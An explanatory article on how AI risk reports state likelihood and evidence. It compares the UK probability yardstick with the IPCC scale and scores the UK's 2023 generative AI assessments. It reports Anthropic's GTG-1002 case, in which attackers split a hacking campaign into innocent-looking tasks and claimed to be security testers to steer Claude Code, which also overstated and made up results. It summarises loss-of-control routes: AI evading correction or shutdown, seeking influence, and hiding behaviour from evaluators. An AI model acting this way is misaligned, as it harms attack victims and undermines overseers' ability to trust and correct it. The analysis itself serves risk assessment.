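# How published AI risk reports state likelihood and strength of evidence

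## Words for likelihood, confidence and strength of evidence

Governments, cyber security agencies, AI developers and panels of scientists publish assessments of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do. They mostly use words such as "highly likely", "a realistic possibility", "could" and "limited evidence" to describe how probable each harm is and how strong the evidence for that judgement is. Readers can take the same word to mean very different probabilities, so some institutions publish a scale that gives each word a range of percentages. Others leave the words undefined.

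A likelihood term is a word or phrase for how probable an event is. It is calibrated if the report defines it as a stated range of percentages. "Could", "may" and "plausible" usually have no such range, so they are uncalibrated. "Calibrated" here means only that the term is defined, so an agency can define "unlikely" precisely and still be wrong most of the times it uses the word.

### Likelihood, severity, evidence and confidence

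A statement about risk can express how likely an event is, how severe it would be, how strong the evidence is, or how sure the assessors are of their judgement. For example, in the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, analysts judged that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". "Unlikely" expresses likelihood, and means 25–35% on the assessment's scale. Severity is the damage that fully automated hacking would do. The analysts did not rate this separately, though they expected digital threats as a group to have the highest impact to 2025. They commented on the evidence by noting that experiments in finding vulnerabilities and evading detection were "significantly less mature". They gave no confidence rating. An example of one would be "We hold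 this judgement with low confidence, because the technology is changing quickly."

Two people can give the same likelihood with very different confidence. Someone who has inspected a coin and found it fair can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone holding a coin that may be weighted, with no idea which way, also has to say 50%, but a few tosses could change that estimate a lot. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines confidence along these lines, as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" on which analysts have assessed a likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, makes the same distinction. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors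 never to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

Strength of evidence is only one of the factors that determine confidence. British analysts rate their confidence High, Moderate or Low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Analysts with excellent sources on a technology that changes every month could still have Low confidence. Limited evidence also doesn't make an event unlikely. If only a handful of researchers have tested whether a new AI model can do something dangerous, the evidence is limited whether the true probability is 5% or 95%.

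Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how severe they think the consequences are. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a probability of infection compared with a probability of death. If the effect carries over to AI, the same reader could take "unlikely" to mean different probabilities in a sentence about a biological weapon and a sentence about email scams.

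### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts express likelihood with the probability yardstick, a table of seven terms issued by the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Defence Intelligence, which supplies intelligence to the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, developed the first common version in the early 2000s (Defence Intelligence, 2023). Agencies across the UK's intelligence assessment community now use an updated version.

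| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The UK government gives two reasons for using a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. First, most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as "55%" would look more precise than it is. Second, a fixed vocabulary keeps analysts from writing sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating one. The government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) add that a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that it can be shown to be wrong.

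*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, contains a judgement that meets that standard. It describes the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks as "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and roughly one in three, which is much higher than many people would guess from the word.

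The gaps between the ranges take up 30 of the 100 percentage points, so no term covers 7%, 22% or 52%. Defence Intelligence explains that the scale is "not continuous to avoid a false impression of accuracy". Presumably this is because no analyst can tell a 35% chance from a 36% chance, and a boundary between two terms at that point would imply that they can. The gaps probably do little to avoid that impression, since the ends of "25–35%" look as exact as those of any other range. An analyst whose estimate is 22% also has to move it up or down to use one of the terms.

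A newer version, dated 24 March 2025, deals with the problem more directly. It keeps the seven terms and their figures but adds an "approximately" sign to most of the range limits, so "unlikely" runs from ≈25% to ≈35%. "Realistic possibility" now stops just short of 50%, so it always means less likely than not. "Remote chance" starts above 0% and "almost certain" ends below 100%, so no term covers impossible or certain events. As of June 2026, the UK government listed no later revision on the publication page.

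The British yardstick is also lopsided, because "likely" spans 20 points and no other term spans more than ten. If an event is "likely", at 55–75%, the chance that it does not happen is 25–45%, which covers all of "unlikely" and half of "realistic possibility". A reader therefore cannot convert "likely" into a single term for the chance that the event does not happen.

### The same words on the IPCC scale

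The IPCC's likelihood scale also has seven terms, two of which are the same words with different meanings.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These ranges are nested, so anything that is "very likely" is also "likely", whereas at most one of the yardstick's terms applies to an event. The scale is also symmetrical. If an outcome is "likely", all the alternatives together are "unlikely".

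"Likely" means 55–75% to a British intelligence analyst and 66–100% to an IPCC author, so the two ranges overlap only between 66% and 75%. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the British yardstick and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. At 97%, the analyst has to write "almost certain", while the IPCC author could still write "likely". The mismatch at the low end matters more for reports about harm. "Unlikely" is 25–35% on the yardstick and 0–33% on the IPCC scale, which also has a term for chances under 1%, whereas the yardstick's lowest band is 0–5%. Someone used to climate reports who reads the NCSC's "unlikely to 2027" may well assume a chance near zero, although the agency defines the word as 25–35%.

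The IPCC also rates confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Author teams choose a level by weighing the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers should not interpret these levels as probabilities.

The two institutions combine likelihood and confidence differently. IPCC authors should assign a likelihood to an event only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding, and they may then leave the confidence unstated. Where scientists understand a process poorly, they should describe the evidence and the agreement without assigning a confidence level. The British guidance has no such threshold. An analyst may call an event "highly likely" with low confidence, so a British likelihood term alone indicates very little about the strength of the evidence behind it.

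### How readers interpret the terms

A scale helps only if readers use it, and psychologists have tested whether they do. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought its authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit. A control group saw only the words. Another group could open the IPCC's table at any time. The rest saw a percentage range beside the term in every sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one within it.

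When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the range the IPCC intended. Including the range in the sentence reduced that to 41%. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC defines it as above 90%. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With ranges in the text, the medians fell to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely".

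The result for the low terms needs some caution, because double negatives probably confused some people. The experimenters rewrote four sentences so that each term had the same number, and this produced statements such as that it is very unlikely that heat waves will not continue to become more frequent. Double negatives cannot explain the misreading of "very likely", which appeared in ordinary sentences.

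Budescu and colleagues also noticed that readers interpret the same likelihood word differently when the event is vague than when it is precise. Readers gave significantly higher estimates for "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a rise in sea level of a stated number of metres. The researchers advise authors to define an event as exactly as possible before giving its probability. This problem could easily arise in AI reports, because readers who agree on what "unlikely" means can still disagree about which cyber attacks count as "advanced".

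*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that followed in 2014, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the words either with the translation table available separately or with the range beside them. In every sample, the public took the statements to be closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Printing the range raised the share of estimates that matched the guidelines from 27% to 40% on average. The share rose most for the extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely", compared with 37% to 43% for "unlikely" and 38% to 48% for "likely".

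The format helped in every language, but about 60% of the answers were still outside the range printed in front of the reader. The IPCC's nested ranges may be partly responsible, because a person who sees "likely (greater than 66%)" may reasonably suppose that "likely" stops where "very likely" starts. Wintle and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that people's prior beliefs about climate change may have affected their answers. Their own experiment avoids both problems by using a US intelligence scale whose ranges do not overlap, and sentences from US intelligence reports written after 2015.

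Their 924 participants were members of the public who had signed up to hear about a research project, a little over half of them Australian. Each read eight sentences in one of four formats and gave a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for what the authors meant. The main measure was the overlap between the participant's range and the official one, as a share of the total span of the two:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_1,U_2)-\max(L_1,L_2)}{\max(U_1,U_2)-\min(L_1,L_2)} \times 100$$

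Here $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of each range. If a participant reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, so the overlap is about 53%. Ranges that do not touch get a negative score.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
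| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a substantial difference. The data partly support the explanation that people do not look things up: 47% of those with the link ever opened the table, and 46% of those with the mouse-over text reported using it. But the overlap among those who did was still only 44% and 49%, respectively. Those who opened the table did so for an average of two of the eight sentences, so they were working from memory most of the time.

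The percentages from these studies cannot be compared with one another because the studies used different scales and measures. The formats ranked in the same order in every experiment, with the printed range first. None of the experiments used sentences about AI or the PHIA yardstick. The UK government states that the yardstick's ranges match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, and data from the 2019 study allow a rough check of that claim. When participants were asked what the words meant to them personally, without a surrounding sentence, their best estimates averaged 75% for "likely" and 22% for "unlikely". On the yardstick, 75% is the top of the range for "likely", and 22% falls in the gap below the range for "unlikely". When the same people read the words in intelligence sentences, their averages were 73% and 29%, both within the yardstick's ranges. These averages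 fit fairly well, but individual readers' estimates varied widely around them, more so for "unlikely" than for "likely".

Both British papers on AI quoted above print the yardstick once and then use the words without the ranges. In the 2019 figures, putting the range in the sentence improved the overlap by 34 points, compared with seven for a separate table. For the NCSC, writing "unlikely (25–35%) to 2027" would add only a few characters. The usual objection is that numbers look as if somebody had calculated them. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011 in which analysts wrote figures such as "1/10" next to their verbal terms. Staff resisted at first for this reason but later got used to the practice.

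Budescu also proposes moving the ranges to match how people already interpret the words. He and his colleagues derived new boundaries from the US sample's answers and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of estimates matched the new ranges, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. He mentions 60–85% as a possible range for "likely". The IPCC was slow to adopt any of these proposals. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes that the framework had not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently.

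In two experiments, Collins and Mandel (2019), *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared forecasts in words with forecasts in numbers. When an event happened after a forecaster had given it a low probability, numbers harmed the forecaster's credibility less than words did. When the event did not happen, words were better for credibility. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. They also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. An official who reads that automated cyber attacks are "unlikely" may take this as advice not to prepare for them, which few people would give if the sentence put the chance at 25–35%.

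## The UK assessment of generative AI risks to 2025

In October 2023, the UK Government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* applied the probability yardstick to AI. The six-page paper is known as Annex B because it accompanied a longer discussion paper, which the government released the week before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Annex B draws on existing and new research, intelligence assessments, expert opinion and "open source" (publicly available) information, but it has no references, so readers cannot tell which judgements rest on secret intelligence and which on published research.

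The analysts explain in the first numbered paragraph why they stopped at 2025. AI was progressing quickly, researchers had not agreed on how to measure and compare models, and the technology's broad capabilities made its effects on safety and security hard to assess. They therefore covered only the key risks, left out military uses and "imposed a limited time horizon to 2025". They also wrote that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations", which is a good reason to be wary of putting percentages on events several years away.

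In the UK government's web version, the yardstick that defines the likelihood terms comes after the conclusions, so someone reading from the beginning sees about two dozen of these terms before reaching their definitions.

### What each term describes

The analysts used yardstick terms 24 times. Five of these uses repeat an earlier claim, which leaves 19 separate claims. The count includes phrases such as "will likely rise" but not comparisons such as "more likely". (The web version prints the paragraph on cyber attacks twice, which adds another "unlikely".)

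| Term | Uses | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 10 | Unanticipated threats or risks will emerge (three times). Less sophisticated attackers will be able to carry out attacks that were previously beyond them (twice). Companies will release larger and better language models. Open-source models will improve. Physical supply chains will still hinder sophisticated physical attacks. Generative AI will multiply safety and security risks. The race between developers will intensify. |
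| Highly likely | 5 | Regulation is failing to anticipate future developments (twice). Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population. Their use of it will make scams, ransomware and other crimes more frequent and sophisticated. Governments will lack full insight into companies' progress. |
| Likely | 5 | Physical security risks will rise (twice). Political activists and lone actors will use generative AI for ideological, political and personal purposes. Risks will compound one another. Increases in risk from converging technologies will come after 2025. |
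| Realistic possibility | 1 | Generative AI will speed up the development of some converging technologies, such as quantum computing and new materials. |
| Unlikely | 2 | The pace of development will slow. Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking. |
| Highly unlikely | 1 | Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones. |
| Remote chance | 0 | None |

Twenty of the 24 uses of probability terms express a probability above 50%, and ten of those are "almost certainly" (95–100%). Some of the "almost certain" claims were very unlikely to be wrong. For example, developers were frequently releasing better open-source models in 2023, so the chance that these models would improve at all was probably closer to 100% than to 95%. The three uses for unanticipated threats are a sensible warning about how little anyone knew, but they don't help officials prepare, because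 the analysts could not name the threats.

The lowest probability term in the assessment is "highly unlikely" (10–20%), so it gives no event a probability below 10%. It may leave out events considered negligible, but a 2% or 3% chance matters a great deal if the harm is severe enough, and the term "remote chance" was available for such probabilities.

### Harms without a likelihood term

Paragraph 10 of Annex B lists six types of risk as the most significant that could materialise by 2025: cyber attacks, new digital vulnerabilities, erosion of trust in information, political and societal influence, insecure use and misuse, and weapon instruction. Only the entry on cyber attacks contains a yardstick term, in the judgement that full automation was unlikely. The other five entries describe what generative AI "can", "could" or "may" do, or what it "risks".

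Weapon instruction is the most striking case because the possible harm is so large. The assessment states that generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. It adds that other barriers, such as acquiring components and tacit knowledge (skill learned by doing), had been falling, and that generative AI "could accelerate this trend". It gives no probability that anyone would attempt such an attack with AI's help, or that the help would make a difference. In the paragraph on terrorism, the only yardstick term is "almost certainly", which applies to supply chains being an impediment. That judgement does not establish how likely an attack is, because it would be correct whether supply chains stopped every attack or only delayed some.

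The entries on politics and trust follow the same pattern. Generative AI tools "can be used" to increase the scale, persuasiveness and frequency of disinformation. Synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026 and "risks eroding" trust in government. One could defend this wording by arguing that what a technology can do is a matter of fact and doesn't need a probability. That argument works for the claim that AI tools had already persuaded people on political issues, which researchers had tested, but less well for the prediction about 2026, which is the kind of sentence the yardstick is partly meant to prevent.

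Annex B also contains many forecasts with a plain "will". Generative AI "will increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats", and risks to political systems "will increase in likelihood". The analysts probably did not intend "will" to express more certainty than "almost certainly", although it does if taken literally. They make nearly the same claim both ways, writing in one place that physical supply chains will "almost certainly remain an impediment" and in another that barriers such as acquiring components and manufacturing equipment "will persist".

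Comparisons are also a problem because they rank events without giving the probability of any of them. "More likely" could mean 80% against 20% or 3% against 2%. The analysts twice call generative AI "more likely" to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, and twice call digital risks the "most likely". The fifth comparison is even harder to interpret because the analysts give only one side of it. They write that criminals would be "less likely to successfully exploit generative AI to create novel malware". They presumably meant less likely than using it for the scams, ransomware and other crimes listed in the assessment's previous sentence.

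Google has since observed attackers using malware that uses AI to rewrite its own code and avoid detection. Sandra Joyce, Google's head of threat intelligence, also describes attackers experimenting with new AI-enabled malware (Joyce, in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*). Neither observation can show that the assessment's "less likely" was wrong, because AI-assisted scams may still be far more common. Malware that runs an AI model also differs somewhat from malware that an AI model created.

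The analysts used one calibrated term for the period after the assessment's 2025 limit, judging that increases in risk from converging technologies would "likely be felt beyond 2025". They set no end date, so the passage of time alone can never prove this judgement wrong.

### Larger models, the pace of progress and open-source models

Readers can check three of the judgements against data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. Its table lists each model's release date, estimates of the computation used to train some of them, and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an aggregate measure of capability.

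The judgement that companies would "almost certainly" release larger, higher-performing language models soon proved correct. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model when Annex B came out, with about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the June 2023 version scores 122 on the index. In July 2024, Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 that took nearly twice as much computation to train and scores 128. Grok 3, which xAI announced in February 2025, took about 17 times as much as GPT-4 and scores 138. The analysts did not forecast how far larger models would lead to much better practical applications by 2025, which they said was "unclear".

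The analysts also thought it "unlikely" (25–35%) that the pace of development would slow. The best score in the table rose from 122 in June 2023 to 141 in December 2024, with OpenAI's o1, and to 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5. That is about 12 points a year in the first period and about 15 in the second, so progress didn't slow by this measure. The comparison is rough because the analysts didn't name a measure of pace. A proper test would also need the rate of progress before October 2023, and the table has few models from that period.

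The evidence on open-source models is better. Epoch AI tracks "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and this is what most people mean by open-source AI. At the end of 2024, V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, scored 132, against 141 for OpenAI's o1. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scored 140, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached 144. On average, the best open-weight models were three months behind the most capable models. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the average lag at four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. All of these measures therefore support the "highly unlikely" judgement. That judgement was not a reason for reassurance, though, because a capability that appears in a commercial model today may be freely downloadable within half a year.

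### Less skilled attackers

The analysts were "almost certain" that generative AI would let less sophisticated attackers carry out "previously unattainable attacks". Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's press release for a report by an international group of scientists. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, which lets them carry out more attacks with less expertise.

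The general trend therefore seems real. It is harder to establish whether these attackers have done things they previously couldn't. An investigator would have to show that a particular person could not have carried out the same attack without AI, and the fact that tools are on sale does not show this.

### GTG-1002 and fully automated hacking

The judgement on hacking needs more careful assessment because attackers came fairly close to full automation before the end of 2025. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, detected an espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

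Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which a human operator entered a target and the attackers' software divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The software passed these tasks to several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude scanned the targets' systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

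Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of GTG-1002's tactical work. People did the rest, including making the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the step from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated them and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

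Some security experts doubt that the AI did even this much. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". It also reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. The 80–90% figure comes from Anthropic's analysis of request volumes and activity patterns, which outsiders cannot repeat. The dispute hardly matters for Annex B, because if the sceptics are right, hacking was even further from full automation in 2025.

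TechInformed reported that the international group of scientists still knew of no fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in early 2026. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review* summarises the scientists' explanation that models lost track of long sequences of steps and could not recover from simple errors without help.

Two companies have since claimed to have found the first such attack. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack it named JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent broke into a server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and left a demand for Bitcoin. Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* reports that the agent diagnosed a failed login, rewrote its own code and got in within 31 seconds. In November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers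 had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time" (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Their software, which Google calls exploit_agent, compares a program before and after a security update to find the flaw the update fixed, then attacks computers that have not installed the update.

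Google's evidence has gaps. Its analysts found stolen data on the hackers' server but did not show that it came from an exploit the software had written, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out. Google also did not disclose how many organisations the hackers had breached, and some of the AI-generated exploits failed (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Still, both claims concern 2026, and as far as anyone has reported, generative AI did not fully automate hacking by the end of 2025. However, Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed, so an earlier attack could have gone unnoticed.

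### The Brier score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability $p$ and an outcome $o$ that equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference over all $N$ forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

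"Unlikely" is a range, so the calculation needs a single number to stand for it. With the midpoint of 30%, and counting fully automated hacking as an event that did not happen, the score for that judgement is

$$(0.30 - 0)^2 = 0.09.$$

The ends of the range give 0.06 and 0.12. If the event had happened, the midpoint would have scored 0.49.

"Highly unlikely", with a midpoint of 15%, would have scored 0.02, which is better. That doesn't mean the analysts should have written it, because a single score can't distinguish good judgement from luck. Suppose the true chance was 30%. A forecaster who says 15% gets a better score than one who says 30% whenever the event fails to happen, which is seven times in ten. The other three times, the 15% forecast scores 0.72 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. Over many such events, the 15% forecasts average 0.23 and the 30% forecasts average 0.21, so the accurate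 forecaster has the better average.

### Judgements that nobody can score

To compute a Brier score, people have to agree on whether the event happened. Perhaps five of the 19 calibrated claims in Annex B are definite enough for that: the two on larger and better models, the two on open-source models and pace, and the one on hacking.

"Fully automate computer hacking" has at least two meanings. It could mean that an AI system carries out one whole attack alone, in which case JADEPUFFER probably qualifies, or that hackers in general are no longer needed, which nothing reported in 2026 comes close to showing. Both meanings give the same answer for 2025, but the answer for 2026 depends on which one is used. It is also unclear whether a person who picks the target or installs the software counts as part of the attack.

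Other claims are vaguer. Nobody measures how fast criminals adopt generative AI, so their rate can't be compared with the general population's. The assessment doesn't say how large an effect would make generative AI a "force multiplier". Checking whether unanticipated risks appeared would require a list of everything people had anticipated in October 2023. Sentences with "can" and "could" are even harder to test, because almost no outcome contradicts them. According to Inside Privacy, a law blog, the 2026 international report found little evidence of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale, though such content is hard to detect. The statement in Annex B that generative AI "can be used" for disinformation would be equally true if the report had found a great deal of evidence.

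The deadline is ambiguous too. "By 2025" could mean before 1 January 2025, about 14 months after publication, or before the end of 2025, about 26 months after. The assessment also refers to "the next 18 months", which points to April 2025. As it turned out, the difference does not affect the judgements on models or hacking. But if Google had found exploit_agent in June 2025, the event described in "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" would have happened before the deadline only if the deadline was the end of 2025.

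### How little a few outcomes can show

Four of the clearest judgements are those on larger models, pace, open-source models overtaking commercial ones, and hacking. All four events went the way the analysts thought more probable. That looks impressive, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. If the midpoints of the ranges were exactly right and the events were independent, the chance of all four going that way would be

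$$0.975 \times 0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.70 \approx 0.41.$$

A perfectly calibrated team would therefore see at least one surprise more often than not. These analysts saw none, which could mean they were too cautious or could be due to chance.

The best way to check the term "unlikely" is to collect many events that analysts described that way and see whether 25–35% of them happened. Annex B contains two such events, a slowdown in progress and fully automated hacking, and neither seems to have happened. The probability of that result is 49% if each event had a 30% chance, 81% if each had a 10% chance and 25% if each had a 50% chance, so two cases can't rule out any of these rates. Even with 20 independent judgements, between two and ten events could easily happen if the true rate were 30%. Reducing the standard error to five percentage points, half the width of the range for "unlikely", would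 take about 84 judgements.

The four outcomes are also probably not independent. A general slowdown in AI would have made both larger models and automated hacking less likely, so the outcomes provide less information than four unrelated ones would. The NCSC's forecast of "unlikely to 2027" for advanced automated attacks will eventually add another case, but it concerns much the same technology.

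## The UK papers on longer-term AI risks

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, which Annex B accompanied, covers what the most capable general-purpose AI models could do in 2023, how they might improve and what harm they might cause. Another annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, looks ahead to 2030. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote it after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Neither paper is a statement of government policy.

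The discussion paper uses likelihood terms without defining them in its main text or glossary. The government writes that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, and that gathering information on targets is "highly likely" to become more effective. Someone who has just read Annex B would assume that these are yardstick terms, and may be right, since the first claim closely resembles a judgement in that annex. But someone who reads only the discussion paper can't tell.

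GO-Science printed the probability yardstick after the main text of Annex A, under its own heading, but didn't state that the paper's terms follow it. If they do, "almost certain" means a chance of at least 95%. GO-Science used that term for three judgements, two that open-source models will improve and one that frontier models will get more capable over the next few years. The judgement on frontier models applies only if developers still have the data, computing power, funding and skills they need. GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely that is, so the overall chance that frontier models improve could be below 95%. It attaches no likelihood term of its own to any of the harms.

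### Existential risk and loss of control

GO-Science defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It writes that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose such a risk if people misuse it, if they fail to control it, or if it pursues objectives in ways its developers did not intend (misalignment). The statement includes no probability and would be true whether the chance were 0.01% or 30%.

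According to the next sentence in Annex A's summary, many experts see this as "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% on the yardstick at the end of the same paper. These experts almost certainly think the chance of AI threatening humanity with extinction or collapse is lower than that. In the body of the paper, GO-Science describes the same opinion as "very low likelihood", which is not a yardstick term and is presumably closer to what the experts meant. "Highly unlikely" is probably just loose wording, but it could mislead readers who look it up in the paper's own table.

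Annex A is more useful on what would have to happen. A model would need some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and would have to defeat people's attempts to stop it. GO-Science lists three routes to catastrophe:

- A misaligned system pursues its goal in a harmful way and avoids correction or being switched off.
- One company gains such a lead that its model controls several key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
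- People come to depend irreversibly on systems they do not fully understand.

A forecaster could estimate the chance of a whole route by multiplying the chances of its steps, each estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened, but GO-Science did not try to do this.

The discussion paper deals with loss of control at greater length. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, which may be cheaper or more effective than human judgement, until taking back control becomes very difficult. They could also lose control to AI systems that actively seek influence. Such a system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed despite countermeasures. The UK government cites some early evidence on capability. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model and afterwards agreed with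 the model's opinion considerably more often. The government concluded that such capabilities were not yet sufficient to pose significant risks, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The government reports that many experts think its likelihood is "very low" and that many are concerned that it is "a real possibility". These descriptions need not conflict, because someone who puts the chance at 3% could agree with both. Two people who agree on the chance could also choose different descriptions because one is more worried than the other. "Many" could mean 5% of a large field or most of it, so it doesn't show the balance of opinion.

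Both papers give figures for when powerful AI might arrive, but neither gives a comparable figure for the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The experts GO-Science spoke to gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, estimates of the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing ranged from 2040 to 2068. GO-Science warns that its own sample was not representative. It also suggests a reason to discount some of the early dates: many of the experts who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally can't inspect the models. The discussion paper cites surveys in which the median researcher gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2035.

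In the discussion paper, the government concludes that "regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". This is a reasonable argument for research, which costs little compared with the possible harm. It would be a poor argument for a more expensive measure, such as delaying a useful model for a year, because whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely the harm is.

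### Five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because forecasts rest on assumptions about the future, often come from a narrow pool of experts, and may leave out factors such as legislation, public acceptance and the effects of combining several AI systems. It therefore wrote scenarios for the longer term, which describe possible futures in some detail without giving their probabilities.

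It began by asking experts which factors were most uncertain and most likely to shape future risks. This produced five "critical uncertainties":

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it, who can access it and what constrains its development
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it and for what
- how far countries cooperate

GO-Science then combined workshops with General Morphological Analysis, in which analysts list the possible states of each factor and look for combinations that could plausibly occur together. Over 30 experts contributed. Even if each of the five factors had only two states, there would be $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so the five scenarios below are a small selection.

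| Scenario | Most capable AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Autonomous agents that plan and learn new skills | Open-source developers release it, so almost anyone can use it | Severe cyber attacks, accidents, terrorists trying to develop bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow systems that automate work well | Large technology companies | Unemployment, poverty and inequality |
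| AI "Wild West" | Moderately capable systems, especially for generating content | Many companies, open-source developers and authoritarian states | Fraud, espionage and misuse on a scale that overwhelms the authorities |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A system that its developer calls AGI | One large company, with others close behind | Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is hiding its behaviour |
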